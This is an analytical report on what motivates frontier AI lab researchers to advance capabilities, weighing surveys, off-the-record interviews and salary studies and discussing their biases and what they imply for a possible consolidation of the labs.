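# Why frontier AI researchers push capabilities: evidence from surveys, interviews and reporting

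## Who frontier AI researchers are and how their motives can be studied

Frontier AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of them keep building the technology even though they expect it to do harm as well as good. Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews staff at the leading companies off the record, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years. She added that it is not uncommon for researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%. Their reasons for continuing matter to policy because any proposal to slow AI down relies on assumptions about what its builders want.

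### The labs and the people in them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. There are a handful of them, according to *Leading AI companies*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that five led in computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The list is somewhat different when companies are ranked by the number of notable models they released in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the Chinese company Alibaba third with 11, behind OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12. Sun's interviews come from the AI community around San Francisco, so they don't show what motivates Alibaba's researchers.

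Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to keep them from doing harm. One project can serve both aims, since a model that follows instructions better is easier to control and also easier to sell. Many researchers describe the goal of capabilities research as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most mental work, though studies define the term differently or leave it undefined. Far more people appear to work on capabilities than on safety. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, a rough estimate that depends on whom one counts.

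It is hard to establish how many people do capabilities research. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), but most of them are probably not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) found that research made up 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%, respectively. If research made up the same share of Anthropic's staff as of its open positions, the company would have about 640 researchers.

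That figure is probably too low. Sales hiring had grown quickly over the previous year, so researchers are likely to make up a larger share of existing staff than of vacancies. Many of the engineers who build training systems also do capabilities work under another job title. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that one listing might lead to ten hires or none. Even total headcount is uncertain for the other labs, and Epoch AI cautions that a newly reported headcount may be months old. A reasonable guess is that the five labs together employ some thousands of capabilities researchers, though this could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

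Sun argues that when very few people have the skill to build a technology, their personal beliefs can settle large decisions about it. She points to labs' $100 million pay packages for researchers they poach from one another, and to DeepMind's early history. Venture capitalists would not fund the company, which had no product or business plan, until Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund backed it because he believed AGI was possible. She also cites Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies, which she attributes to the beliefs of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

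But Nosek and Amodei controlled money or a company. If an ordinary researcher loses enthusiasm and leaves, another applicant may take the job, in which case that researcher's reasons have little effect on the pace. Reasons that many researchers share can have more effect, because a lab cannot easily replace a large part of its scarce staff at once.

### Why motives bear on a merger of the labs

A joint project is a single organisation, national or international, that would do the frontier development now done by rival labs, and consolidation is the merging of those labs into it. Whether consolidation would slow AI development depends on why researchers push capabilities. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories accept that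 slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Their position is close to conditional restraint, a willingness to slow down if rivals verifiably do the same. If most capabilities researchers hurry only because their rivals do, a merger would remove their reason to hurry. A researcher who works out of curiosity, or who thinks each year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented, would still have the same reason to hurry in a joint project.

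### Five motives

Curiosity is interest in the problem itself, such as how intelligence works or whether a new training method will succeed. Recognition is the wish for credit and status, including the wish to be first. Money covers salary and equity (a share in the company), and people want it out of fear as well as greed. Sun has met many young workers who sought jobs at AI labs because they worried about a "permanent underclass" of people left without economic power once machines do most of the work. Belief in great benefits is the expectation that advanced AI will do enough good to justify its risks. Sun's interviewees spoke of an end to disease, much cheaper goods, and lives free of demeaning work.

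The better-us argument has more steps. It starts from the inevitability belief, that AGI will be built whatever any one person or lab does. It adds that a careful group would build AGI more safely than a careless one, and that one's own group is careful. It concludes that one's own group should build it. Each step can fail separately. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable may doubt that their employer is any more careful than the rest. The inevitability belief then gives them no reason to join in, though it may make them feel less guilty if they joined for the money.

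Most people presumably hold several of these motives at once. Sun sketches the reasoning of a worried employee at Anthropic, who starts with the inevitability belief (if Anthropic leaves the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google will stay in it), moves to the better-us argument (from the inside one could at least help to make a safer product), and ends with money (one might as well get paid and secure a stake in the future). Such a mix makes behaviour hard to predict, because any one of the motives might be enough on its own. An employee could sincerely name rivalry as the main reason for working fast and still work just as fast after the rivals had gone.

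The scheme also leaves out a view Sun has heard from a few prominent people in AI, who expressed indifference to whether humans stay in charge, or even a preference for a world run by AIs. One told her he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. His remark shows curiosity, but also a view about who deserves the future. Sun considers such opinions uncommon inside the labs.

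A motive for joining a lab can differ from a motive for pushing its pace. According to a friend of Sun's who studied for a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, about half of her cohort chose to finish early to take jobs at AI labs. This is one person's account of one cohort. Even if it is typical, it is evidence about where people want to work, and a graduate who joins for the salary may have no view on how soon the next model should come out. Some motives for joining are also reasons to want speed. The better-us argument depends on the careful group staying at the front, since a careful lab that falls behind has little influence over how AGI gets built, so an employee who accepts the argument has a reason to want the lab to move quickly. Equity works in a similar way if investors reward the leading lab. Curiosity is less connected to speed, although a researcher who wants to see how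 a larger model behaves does need someone to train it.

### Kinds of evidence and their errors

A stated motive is a reason a person gives when asked, while a revealed motive is one an observer infers from what the person does, especially when the person gives something up to do it.

The simplest way to collect stated motives is to give people a list of reasons and have them rate the importance of each. Ratings are easy to compare across thousands of respondents. But respondents can mark every reason as very important, and they tend to overrate the reasons that make them look good, a problem known as social desirability bias. This bias would probably inflate ratings for benefit to humanity and deflate ratings for money and fame. However, which answers look good depends on the audience. Sun describes a fashion in Silicon Valley for what she calls vice signalling, in which founders boast of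 plans to replace all human labour and treat caution as low-status. She thinks this attitude is weaker inside the AI labs than among start-ups and their investors. Where it prevails, a researcher might hide a moral motive and exaggerate a selfish one.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one option or rank several, so they cannot approve of everything, but the result depends heavily on which options the researcher wrote and how they were worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method behind a large recurring survey of AI researchers' forecasts, reports that answers shifted with apparently unimportant changes of wording, so the organisers gave different respondents different versions of some questions.

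Survey questions can also assume a belief that a study of motives would need to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some of the survey's questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist, and that Dietterich noted that not every AI researcher takes this for granted. The assumption may be harmless in a question about consequences, but in a question about motives it would make the belief that such machines are inevitable look more common than it is.

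Open interviews let people give reasons that no questionnaire writer thought of, and a promise to keep the conversation off the record makes it easier to be candid. That promise also prevents outsiders from checking who spoke or how typical they were. Interviews are particularly prone to justification after the fact, in which a person who took a job for one reason later explains it by a better one, often sincerely. The order of questions can encourage this. Sun says she would hear a researcher's fears about job losses or catastrophe and then ask why they were doing the work and whether it felt dissonant. Someone who answers at that point is defending a choice, and may give the reason that defends it best. Jokes can also make motives harder to interpret. Sun says most people who talk about the permanent underclass do not believe in it literally, but she takes the joke seriously because she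 has seen people change jobs over the worry behind it.

Private documents that later become public, such as emails released in a lawsuit, avoid some of the problems with interviews. The writer was not trying to impress an interviewer, and the documents record what the person said at the time, before there was a decision to justify. But the writer was usually trying to persuade somebody, perhaps a recruit or an investor, and lawyers select documents to win a case. Far more of these documents also come from founders and executives than from the researchers who work for them.

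Actions that require sacrifice are harder to fake. A person who resigns and gives up equity has shown that something mattered more than the equity. The motive may remain unclear, since the person could have feared the technology, quarreled with a manager, or planned to found a rival company. Judging how much someone gave up also takes some care. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the language of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, Axios reported, so employees who signed it were not necessarily defying their employer. The 1,200 signatories are lab employees, a group that includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

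Evidence from actions is also subject to a selection effect, a pattern caused by who joins or leaves a group. If people who fear AGI avoid or quit the labs, the remaining staff will look hopeful even if working at a lab has never changed anyone's mind.

### Published authors and frontier staff

Surveys are also subject to nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Its size depends on the share of people who do not reply and on how far their views differ from those of the people who do. Suppose 15% of the people invited reply and 60% of them name curiosity as their main motive, but only 40% of those who did not reply would have done so. The true figure is then 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 40 = 43%, and the survey overstates it by 17 points. If the two groups did not differ, a 15% response rate would cause no such bias.

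The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 responded. It paid participants, sent reminders, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI risk would not be especially likely to respond. A later and larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

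Critics still suspect that the sample is skewed. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not generally answer strangers who ask her for more work. She told Scientific American that people with less email, probably more junior ones, are more likely to respond. AI Impacts points out that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction or similar disaster, 5%, as the whole sample. This makes it unlikely that worried volunteers produced the result. But the check covers only that question and does not show that respondents and non-respondents have similar reasons for doing their work.

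A larger problem for studying frontier researchers is that surveys of this kind invite people who have published papers, while companies build nearly all the leading systems. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in the data that Stanford HAI used, industry alone produced 87 and academia alone produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of some of their largest models. Much of the work at the frontier therefore leaves no paper from which a survey organiser could take an author's address. But a company can keep such details secret and still let its staff publish on other subjects, so these figures do not show how many frontier researchers the surveys miss.

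The survey's overall results could hide the views of frontier lab staff. If 1,000 of the 20,000 people invited worked on capabilities at frontier labs and replied at the same rate as everyone else, they would supply 5% of the answers. Even if they all disagreed with the rest of the field, the headline figure would move by at most five percentage points. Only a separate count for frontier staff would reveal the difference. AI Impacts compared respondents in industry with those in academia, and both groups gave a median risk of at least 5%, but "industry" covers far more companies than the five labs.

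People also move between the two populations. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a meeting of AI researchers in San Francisco where participants worried that too much talent was becoming concentrated in a few closed labs. Some of the academic authors who answer a survey one year will be lab employees the next. Many of those who stay in universities have turned down the chance to leave, so their motives may differ from those of the colleagues who left.

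## What AI researchers say drives them

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking a representative sample of frontier lab researchers why they do their work. The closest substitutes are a survey of AI graduates that is almost seven years old, a journalist's private interviews with lab staff, and a small survey of academics who study AI in games. Their findings differ on how much researchers care about doing good, and much of the difference probably comes from how the question was asked.

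### CSET's survey of AI graduates

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey of 254 people with AI doctorates from top-ranked US universities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, ran the survey between November 2019 and January 2020, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results are now historical evidence, because they predate the current race between the labs and the pay that came with it.

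Aiken and colleagues listed nearly 3,500 people who had written an AI-related dissertation at one of 20 leading US programmes between 2014 and 2018. They emailed the 2,325 people whose addresses they had, and 11% completed the survey. Of those who answered, 58% were US citizens and 83% worked in the United States. Slightly more than half worked in academia, and 38%, or about 97 people, worked in the private sector. Those 97 were spread over companies of every kind, so probably very few were at what are now frontier labs.

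The survey's respondents answered two questions about the same set of job factors. In one, they picked up to five that had mattered most in their actual decision about where to work after the PhD. In the other, about an ideal job, they rated each factor as extremely, somewhat or not at all important in making a job attractive.

Respondents rated four factors highest for an ideal job: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, the freedom to pursue their research interests, and interesting technical challenges. Between 64% and 70% called each of these extremely important. Location and salary came next. Social impact, family considerations, and access to computing power and data had the lowest average scores. Still, about half of respondents rated social impact as extremely important, roughly as many as for location and salary, and a majority considered every factor at least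 somewhat important.

These factors only partly match the motives that matter for the pace of AI. Research interests and technical challenges are close to curiosity, and salary is a financial motive. "Growth" is harder to place, because it could have meant learning, promotion or a larger salary later on. Good colleagues are a reason to prefer one employer over another and have little to do with whether AI should advance quickly. The factors also don't include recognition or the belief that AI is coming anyway, so someone who had gone into AI because of that belief would have had no obvious answer to choose.

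A more recent survey shows how much results depend on the options listed. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), 129 computer science students in Canada and the United States ranked six considerations in their job searches: pay, location, work-life balance, workplace culture, ethical concerns and professional development. Interest in the work was not among the six, but some students wrote in enjoyment and mental stimulation. Without the write-in option, the results would have suggested that interest played no part.

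Access to computing power has probably changed in importance more than any of CSET's other factors. In 2019 a researcher could do respected work on modest hardware. Training the most capable models now requires working for one of a few organisations, so a researcher motivated purely by curiosity may care a great deal about which organisations own the chips.

### Ideal jobs and real choices

Respondents' actual job choices differed somewhat from their ideals. Location was an important consideration for 63% when they chose a job after the PhD, although only about half called it extremely important in an ideal job. Social impact appeared less relevant to their actual choice than to their ideal job. One simple explanation would be that people value social impact in principle but settle for a convenient location.

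That explanation is less certain because the two questions had different formats. Respondents could rate every factor extremely important in an ideal job, but they could name at most five considerations in their real decision, so one would expect most factors to lose support. The drop in support for social impact may therefore reflect this limit. The increase for location is better evidence because it happened despite the limit.

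When the PhDs began their doctorates, 80% were interested in an academic career in the United States and 60% in a job in the US private sector (they could name up to three career tracks). A separate CSET analysis of the CVs of graduates from the same programmes found only 34% working in academia and 60% in the private sector. Many who had hoped to become professors evidently ended up in companies. Some probably preferred the pay or the resources, and others may never have received an academic offer, so the move alone doesn't show their motive.

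US citizens and international graduates gave different reasons. Among US citizens, 42% named social impact as an important consideration in their decision and 43% named being close to family and friends. Only 12% of the international graduates working in the United States named family and friends. Of this group, 61% named salary, compared with 41% of US citizens, and 44% named immigration concerns, which no US citizen did.

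International researchers don't necessarily care more about money. When Aiken and colleagues asked about an ideal job, they found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the importance of salary. The gap appeared only in the real decision, where circumstances matter more. For example, a graduate whose family lives on another continent can't take a job near them, which frees one of the five choices for something else. The percentages are also fairly rough, because the sample included only 69 international graduates working in the United States.

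### Ratings of universities, companies and government

Each respondent also rated how attractive a typical job would be in two randomly assigned sectors, which gave about 100 ratings per sector. The table shows these ratings and the share of all respondents who said they were likely to consider a job in each sector.

| Sector | Likely to consider a job there | Main attractions | Main weaknesses |
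|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 75% | Colleagues, technical challenges, research freedom | Salary |
| Large companies | 68% | Salary, computing power and data | No clear weakness reported |
| Small companies | 44% | Opportunities for growth | Computing power and data |
| Non-profits | 34% | Social impact | Salary |
| Government | 31% | Social impact | Growth, colleagues, research freedom, salary |

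Academia had the highest average rating, with large companies close behind. But academics were over-represented in the sample, and respondents slightly favoured their own sector, so a representative sample might have put large companies first.

The low rating for government is harder to explain away. Respondents considered government jobs less attractive than jobs in academia or large companies on every factor except social impact. Government came last among sectors for growth, colleagues and research freedom, three of the four factors respondents cared about most. This would matter if a government ran a joint project. Unfamiliarity could be part of the problem, since fewer than one in five respondents had ever heard from a government or non-profit recruiter, while most had heard from a company or a university. Aiken and colleagues say they can't tell whether more recruiting would make people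 more willing to consider such jobs.

### What can be concluded from an 11% response rate

CSET invited 2,325 people and 254 responded, so the views of the other 2,071 are unknown. If 70% of respondents (about 178 people) hold some view, such as that technical challenges are extremely important, the answers alone put the share of everyone invited who holds it anywhere between about 8% and 97%. The low figure assumes that no nonrespondents share the view (178 ÷ 2,325), and the high figure assumes that they all do ((178 + 2,071) ÷ 2,325).

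Narrowing this range requires assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. If the 254 who answered were effectively a random sample of everyone invited, the true figure would very probably be within about six points of 70%.

This assumption has some support. The respondents matched CSET's full list of graduates in where they took their first degree, the country where they worked and the year they finished their doctorate. Including another 39 people who answered only part of the survey did not change any of the results. It's also less obvious why a survey about careers would attract people who love technical challenges than why one about the dangers of AI might attract people with strong opinions.

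The main evidence that the sample is unrepresentative is that 54% worked in academia, compared with 34% in CSET's analysis of CVs. Universities publish staff email addresses, and academics may be more willing to help with other people's research. Correcting for this alone would not change the results much. If academics were 20 percentage points more likely than everyone else to hold a given view, reducing their share of the sample by 20 points would lower the overall figure by only about four points (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04).

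But that correction assumes that the company researchers who answered resemble those who didn't. For frontier labs, this is the weakest assumption, since people working long hours to finish a model are presumably among the least likely to spend 18 minutes on a survey. If only half of the majority who didn't respond shared the view, the true figure would be about 52%, not 70%. A difference that large could easily erase the gap between CSET's top factors and salary or location, so I would not put much weight on the exact order of the factors.

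The broad result has some outside support. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, surveyed more than 500 people who publish at the leading machine learning conferences. *Skilled and Mobile*, also from GovAI, reports that a country's professional opportunities were the most common factor in researchers' decisions about where to move. Choosing a country is different from choosing an employer, but this finding also suggests that many researchers put the work before other considerations.

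### Newer surveys

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues used US Census employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. They found that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. A graduate who put salary in the second tier in 2019 might answer differently if offered pay on that scale.

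Pay ranked first in the most relevant newer survey of job preferences. Semafor and G42's *What AI Experts Want From Their Employers* covers 750 people in the United States who had AI-related duties in technology jobs in late 2024. When they named the three things most likely to make them seriously consider an offer, 38% chose base salary and bonuses, 33% the chance to work on cutting-edge AI, and 13% a match between their values and the company's purpose. The report's introduction contradicts these figures by stating that pay matters less than cutting-edge projects. Semafor's commercial content studio produced the report in a paid partnership with G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi.

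The survey is better evidence about corporate IT departments than about frontier labs, so it doesn't necessarily show that researchers have become more interested in money since 2019. Only 208 of the 750 respondents described their work as focused on research, and 70% of those were interested in moving into IT infrastructure and support, an uncommon ambition among people who design frontier models. About half said they would consider switching jobs for a base salary between $100,000 and $200,000. In the research-focused group, 44% would immediately consider an offer with a higher salary, compared with 62% of people who put AI systems into use.

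Existing surveys of lab employees have concentrated on subjects other than what drives them. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic staff with US adults, and its main findings concern what each group expects from AI. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has opened an anonymous survey to staff at six frontier companies, with questions about whether and how they can raise concerns.

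AIWI's precautions illustrate how hard it is to survey lab staff. It doesn't record internet addresses, advises people to use a personal device on a private network, and lets them withhold their employer's name. To check that these anonymous respondents really work at a lab, it includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. A survey of lab staff about their motives would face the same trade-off between candour and verification.

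Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. Candidates who want the job can guess the right answer, so their answers may not reveal their motives. According to a source familiar with the matter, chief executive Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, so he apparently doesn't think the interview has settled the issue.

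### Jasmine Sun's interviews inside the labs

Jasmine Sun interviewed individual researchers from the frontier labs off the record. She told 80,000 Hours that she sat down with them for an hour at a time, and that some were friends or acquaintances and others were strangers. She asked for their broad views on AI, how it would affect the world, and how hopeful or worried they were.

She regularly asked them what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets B grades and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whether libertarian, left-wing or uninterested in politics, admitted they had no idea. It was a clever question because it called for a practical answer and gave people little chance to recite their company's position.

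Sun asked lab researchers why they were building the technology, and she judged that the most common answer was probably that it would bring great benefits. The belief that it was inevitable was also widespread. Many cared "somewhat" about having a financial stake in the future, which she describes as an addition to their other reasons. Few were indifferent to whether humans stay in control.

Sun doesn't say how many researchers she interviewed or how many gave each answer. In her *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she mentions more than 50 interviews for a New York Times essay on AI and work, but those included economists, policy experts and policymakers. "Common" could mean eight people out of ten or 20 out of 40. Nobody else can use her interview notes to decide whether an answer about helping to make AI safer belongs under great benefits or the better-us argument.

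Sun's access is both the main strength of this evidence and a source of bias. She worked at the publishing platform Substack for four years, mostly as a product manager, and much of her social life is among people in technology. She told the political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that many people in AI wish they could speak more openly about the risks, but that their companies restrict what they can say. Some encouraged her to write about the harm they expected AI to do to young workers. People with such worries have more reason to talk to a journalist than their contented colleagues do. I suspect that the people she spoke to are more troubled than lab employees as a whole, though no one has the data to check.

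Sun offers one piece of indirect support for her view that researchers care about more than money. She argues that some executives who don't care much about AI safety pretend to, because they would otherwise fail to recruit the best researchers. If she is right, executives with a lot at stake believe that safety concerns affect where researchers work. But this is her interpretation of what the executives are thinking.

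Hayden Field, another reporter who covers the labs, puts even less weight on money. In The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, Field argues that ideology and mission motivate these researchers more than pay because they are already rich enough. Sun agrees that the belief in AI's benefits is sincere but gives more weight to the fear of a permanent underclass. The two accounts may partly describe different people, since a senior researcher choosing between rival labs has less to fear than a student who has yet to get into one.

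Sun also met teams from most of the important Chinese AI and robotics labs on a group trip in 2026. The AI researchers there defined AGI as building their own replacements, and they spoke eagerly about doing it. But the Chinese technology workers she met seemed less comfortable discussing social questions than Americans, and she warns that censorship distorts what people say about AI's effects. People are also much less likely to speak candidly during a group company visit than in an hour alone with a friend, so almost nothing is known about whether Chinese researchers share the motives she found in San Francisco.

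### Asking researchers outright

For *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) surveyed researchers about why they did their work. He contacted 114 lead authors of papers at two 2021 conferences on AI and games, invited them to share the survey with their co-authors, and received 27 replies. He advises treating the numbers as anecdotal, which seems right.

The design is still better than that of some larger surveys. Cook asked people to explain in their own words why they had written a recent paper before showing them a list of motives to rate, so the list could not influence their explanations. Around half mentioned personal interest without prompting. Of the 25 who answered this open question, five wanted the games industry to take up their work, four wanted it put to practical use, three wanted to do something new, and three hoped to benefit AI as a field.

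The ratings showed the same pattern, with personal interest averaging highest of any motive, at 4.7 out of 5, and commercialisation lowest, at 1.93. Among respondents under 30, commercialisation averaged 1.5. Cook warns that people may not like to admit they care about money. The question also asked only about commercialisation, which means turning research into products or companies, and a researcher with no interest in that could still choose an employer for the salary.

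Cook also read every AI paper from one of the two conferences to see how the authors justified their research. They cited lower costs for game developers, new capabilities and the size of the games market. None mentioned personal interest, though it was the strongest motive in the survey. Cook admits that he did this too when he was a doctoral student. He was curious whether a program could invent games, but he wrote, without evidence, that such programs would save developers work. Published reasons can therefore differ from private ones even when the private ones aren't shameful. These researchers left out curiosity because they didn't expect reviewers to accept it as a justification.

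### Where the accounts agree and differ

In all three accounts, people most often gave reasons other than money for their work. CSET's graduates put research interests and technical challenges above salary, Cook's respondents named personal interest, and Sun's interviewees spoke of a better world. Social desirability bias could have affected all three. Sun's promise of confidentiality should have reduced that bias, and money does feature more in her account than in Cook's. But her interviewees also had far more money on offer than an academic who studies games.

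The sources disagree about social benefit. It was in the lowest tier in CSET's survey, and few of Cook's respondents mentioned anything like it, but Sun heard it more than any other reason. Curiosity did well in both surveys but is missing from Sun's list of common answers.

The simplest explanation is that Sun's interviewees were defending a choice, and interesting mathematics is a poor defence of research that might put millions of people out of work. CSET asked people what makes a job attractive. Interesting problems are a good answer to that question, and few people choose an employer to save the world. If this is right, the same researcher could truthfully give both answers, and neither the survey nor the interviews would show which motive was stronger.

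The researchers themselves may also differ. A graduate who worked on image recognition in 2019 had little reason to think the job would help end all disease, while frontier lab researchers in 2026 have reason to. People who believe strongly in AI's benefits may also be more likely to join a lab. I think the wording of the questions explains more of the gap, mainly because curiosity drew so many people into the profession and is unlikely to have vanished from it.

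Enthusiasm for the work would not make AI researchers very unusual, either. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, found that a third of workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, just over a quarter mainly for the pay, and 17% mainly for social status. The survey's categories differ too much from CSET's for a direct comparison.

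The best way to separate these explanations would be to ask frontier lab staff, in random order, what makes a job attractive and why they build something they consider dangerous. If curiosity were the most common answer to one question and social benefit the most common answer to the other, the wording would explain the difference. Anthropic already surveys its employees about the future of AI, so it could easily add both questions, although staff might hesitate to be honest with their employer about money.

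## Curiosity, recognition and the wish to be first

Curiosity rated highly in the surveys of AI researchers, but it is not among the common answers that Jasmine Sun heard inside the labs. Part of the confusion arises because people use the word for several different motives. A researcher may enjoy working on a problem, want colleagues to admire the result, or want to get the result before anybody else does. These motives usually all lead people to work hard on difficult questions, so the difference between them shows only when circumstances change.

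### How to tell them apart

Researchers who enjoy the problem need an interesting question, the equipment to study it and the freedom to pursue it. Their own lab's secrecy affects them fairly little, because they still learn the answer, but secrecy at other labs hides results they would like to read. Researchers who want recognition need an audience, which scientists have traditionally found by publishing papers under their own names.

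The wish to be first depends on having rivals, and in science it is closely tied to recognition. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) draws on the sociologist Robert Merton to explain that scientists get credit for a discovery by announcing it first, so teams that pursue the same question end up racing. A company can also be first without publishing anything, for example by releasing the most capable model.

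The table shows how a researcher with only one of these motives would probably react to four events.

| Event | Enjoys the problem | Wants recognition | Wants to be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes the answer | Glad to learn it, though sorry not to have solved it | Disappointed | Disappointed |
| The lab restricts publication | Little change | Complains or leaves | Little change if the lab still leads |
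| The lab moves staff to product work | Complains or leaves | Stays if the product is admired | Stays if the product helps the lab to lead |
| The lab falls behind | Little change if the work stays interesting | May leave for a more admired lab | Works faster, or leaves for the leader |

### Hinton and the pull of discovery

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, gave the best-known statement of curiosity as a reason to build AI. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him talking at a conference with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had warned about superintelligent machines. Hinton did not expect AI before 2070, and he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is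 too sweet". The word "sweet" echoed Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb.

This is fairly strong evidence, because social desirability bias would have pushed him towards the respectable arguments he set aside. Still, he thought the danger was more than 50 years away, so the remark doesn't show that he would have continued if he had expected AI within five years. "Discovery" is also ambiguous. It could mean the pleasure of finding something out or of being the person who finds it.

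Hinton's career supports the first reading. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he connects his interest in memory with holograms. If you cut a hologram in half, each half still contains the whole image, only fuzzier, and he found this a much more interesting model of memory than the usual filing cabinet. His later work on neural networks was obscure and seemed fruitless for a long time, according to WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. Someone who mainly wanted fame or money could have found a quicker route. But radio programmes rarely interview people who spent decades on an unpopular idea that failed. Hinton may also have persisted partly because he expected his critics to admit one day that he had been right, which would be a wish for recognition.

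By May 2023 he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI, according to Fortune (2023), which cited his interview with the New York Times. He consoled himself with what he called the "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. His 2015 statement is better evidence of what drove him, because in it he was explaining why he was doing the research, not how he lived with having done it.

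### Statements from current researchers

Lab staff who have written about their own choices describe more mixed motives. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) explains moving from a postdoctoral post at Berkeley to Anthropic mostly as a search for a field with more chances for young people, which might mean chances to discover something, to become known or simply to get a permanent job. Yao still considers theoretical physics amazing and intellectually challenging training, so a lack of hard problems was not the reason for leaving.

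Yao was too busy at Anthropic to write this account, and finished it only after resigning in September 2025, during a week's break before starting at Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) linked staff burnout at DeepMind to its stalled models and missed deadlines. Reports of very long hours at the labs are mostly anecdotal, and long hours are weak evidence of curiosity, because a deadline, a demanding manager or the fear of losing to a rival can also keep people working late. How researchers choose to spend unassigned time would be better evidence.

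Sun described a choice of that kind to 80,000 Hours. She said her friend's classmates at Berkeley had designed their dissertations around research that would help them get jobs at AI labs, and many left their doctorates early to take those jobs. Doctoral students have unusual freedom to follow their interests, and these students apparently used it to please future employers, though they may also have found the topics interesting.

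### Do scientists accept lower pay for research freedom?

A researcher who accepts a lower salary in exchange for scientific freedom reveals a motive through action. Comparing salaries between employers that allow this freedom and those that don't can be a misleading way to look for such a sacrifice, because better scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

Suppose a strong candidate has two offers of $80,000 from employers that permit publication and one of $100,000 from an employer that forbids it. A weaker candidate has one offer of $40,000 with publication and two of $50,000 without. Each would have to give up 20% of their pay to publish. Yet the average offer is about $66,700 both with and without publication, so someone comparing only the averages would conclude that publishing costs nothing.

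Stern solved this problem by comparing several offers to the same person. Between June 1998 and June 1999 he surveyed biologists looking for permanent research posts, most of them postdoctoral researchers. His main sample contained 66 people who had received 166 offers. For each offer, they reported the salary and whether they would be allowed to publish, among other conditions. He then estimated an equation of this form:

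ln(salary of offer *j* to scientist *i*) = *aᵢ* + *b* × *Pᵢⱼ* + error

Here *P* is 1 if the employer permits publication and 0 if it doesn't, *b* measures the difference in pay associated with permission, and *aᵢ* is a separate pay level for each scientist, which accounts for differences in ability. Without the separate pay levels, *b* was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With them, it was −0.27, so offers with permission to publish paid about 24% less. That is roughly $14,000 a year on the average salary offer of a little over $60,000.

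Scientists may value publishing even more than the 24% suggests. Employers can also benefit from it, for example by learning about new discoveries sooner, and may pay their scientists more as a result. The 24% is net of any such increase in pay.

The estimate is fragile, though. More than 90% of the offers permitted publication, so it depends on roughly a dozen that didn't. When Stern excluded university jobs and postdoctoral posts, the discount became somewhat smaller and only marginally significant.

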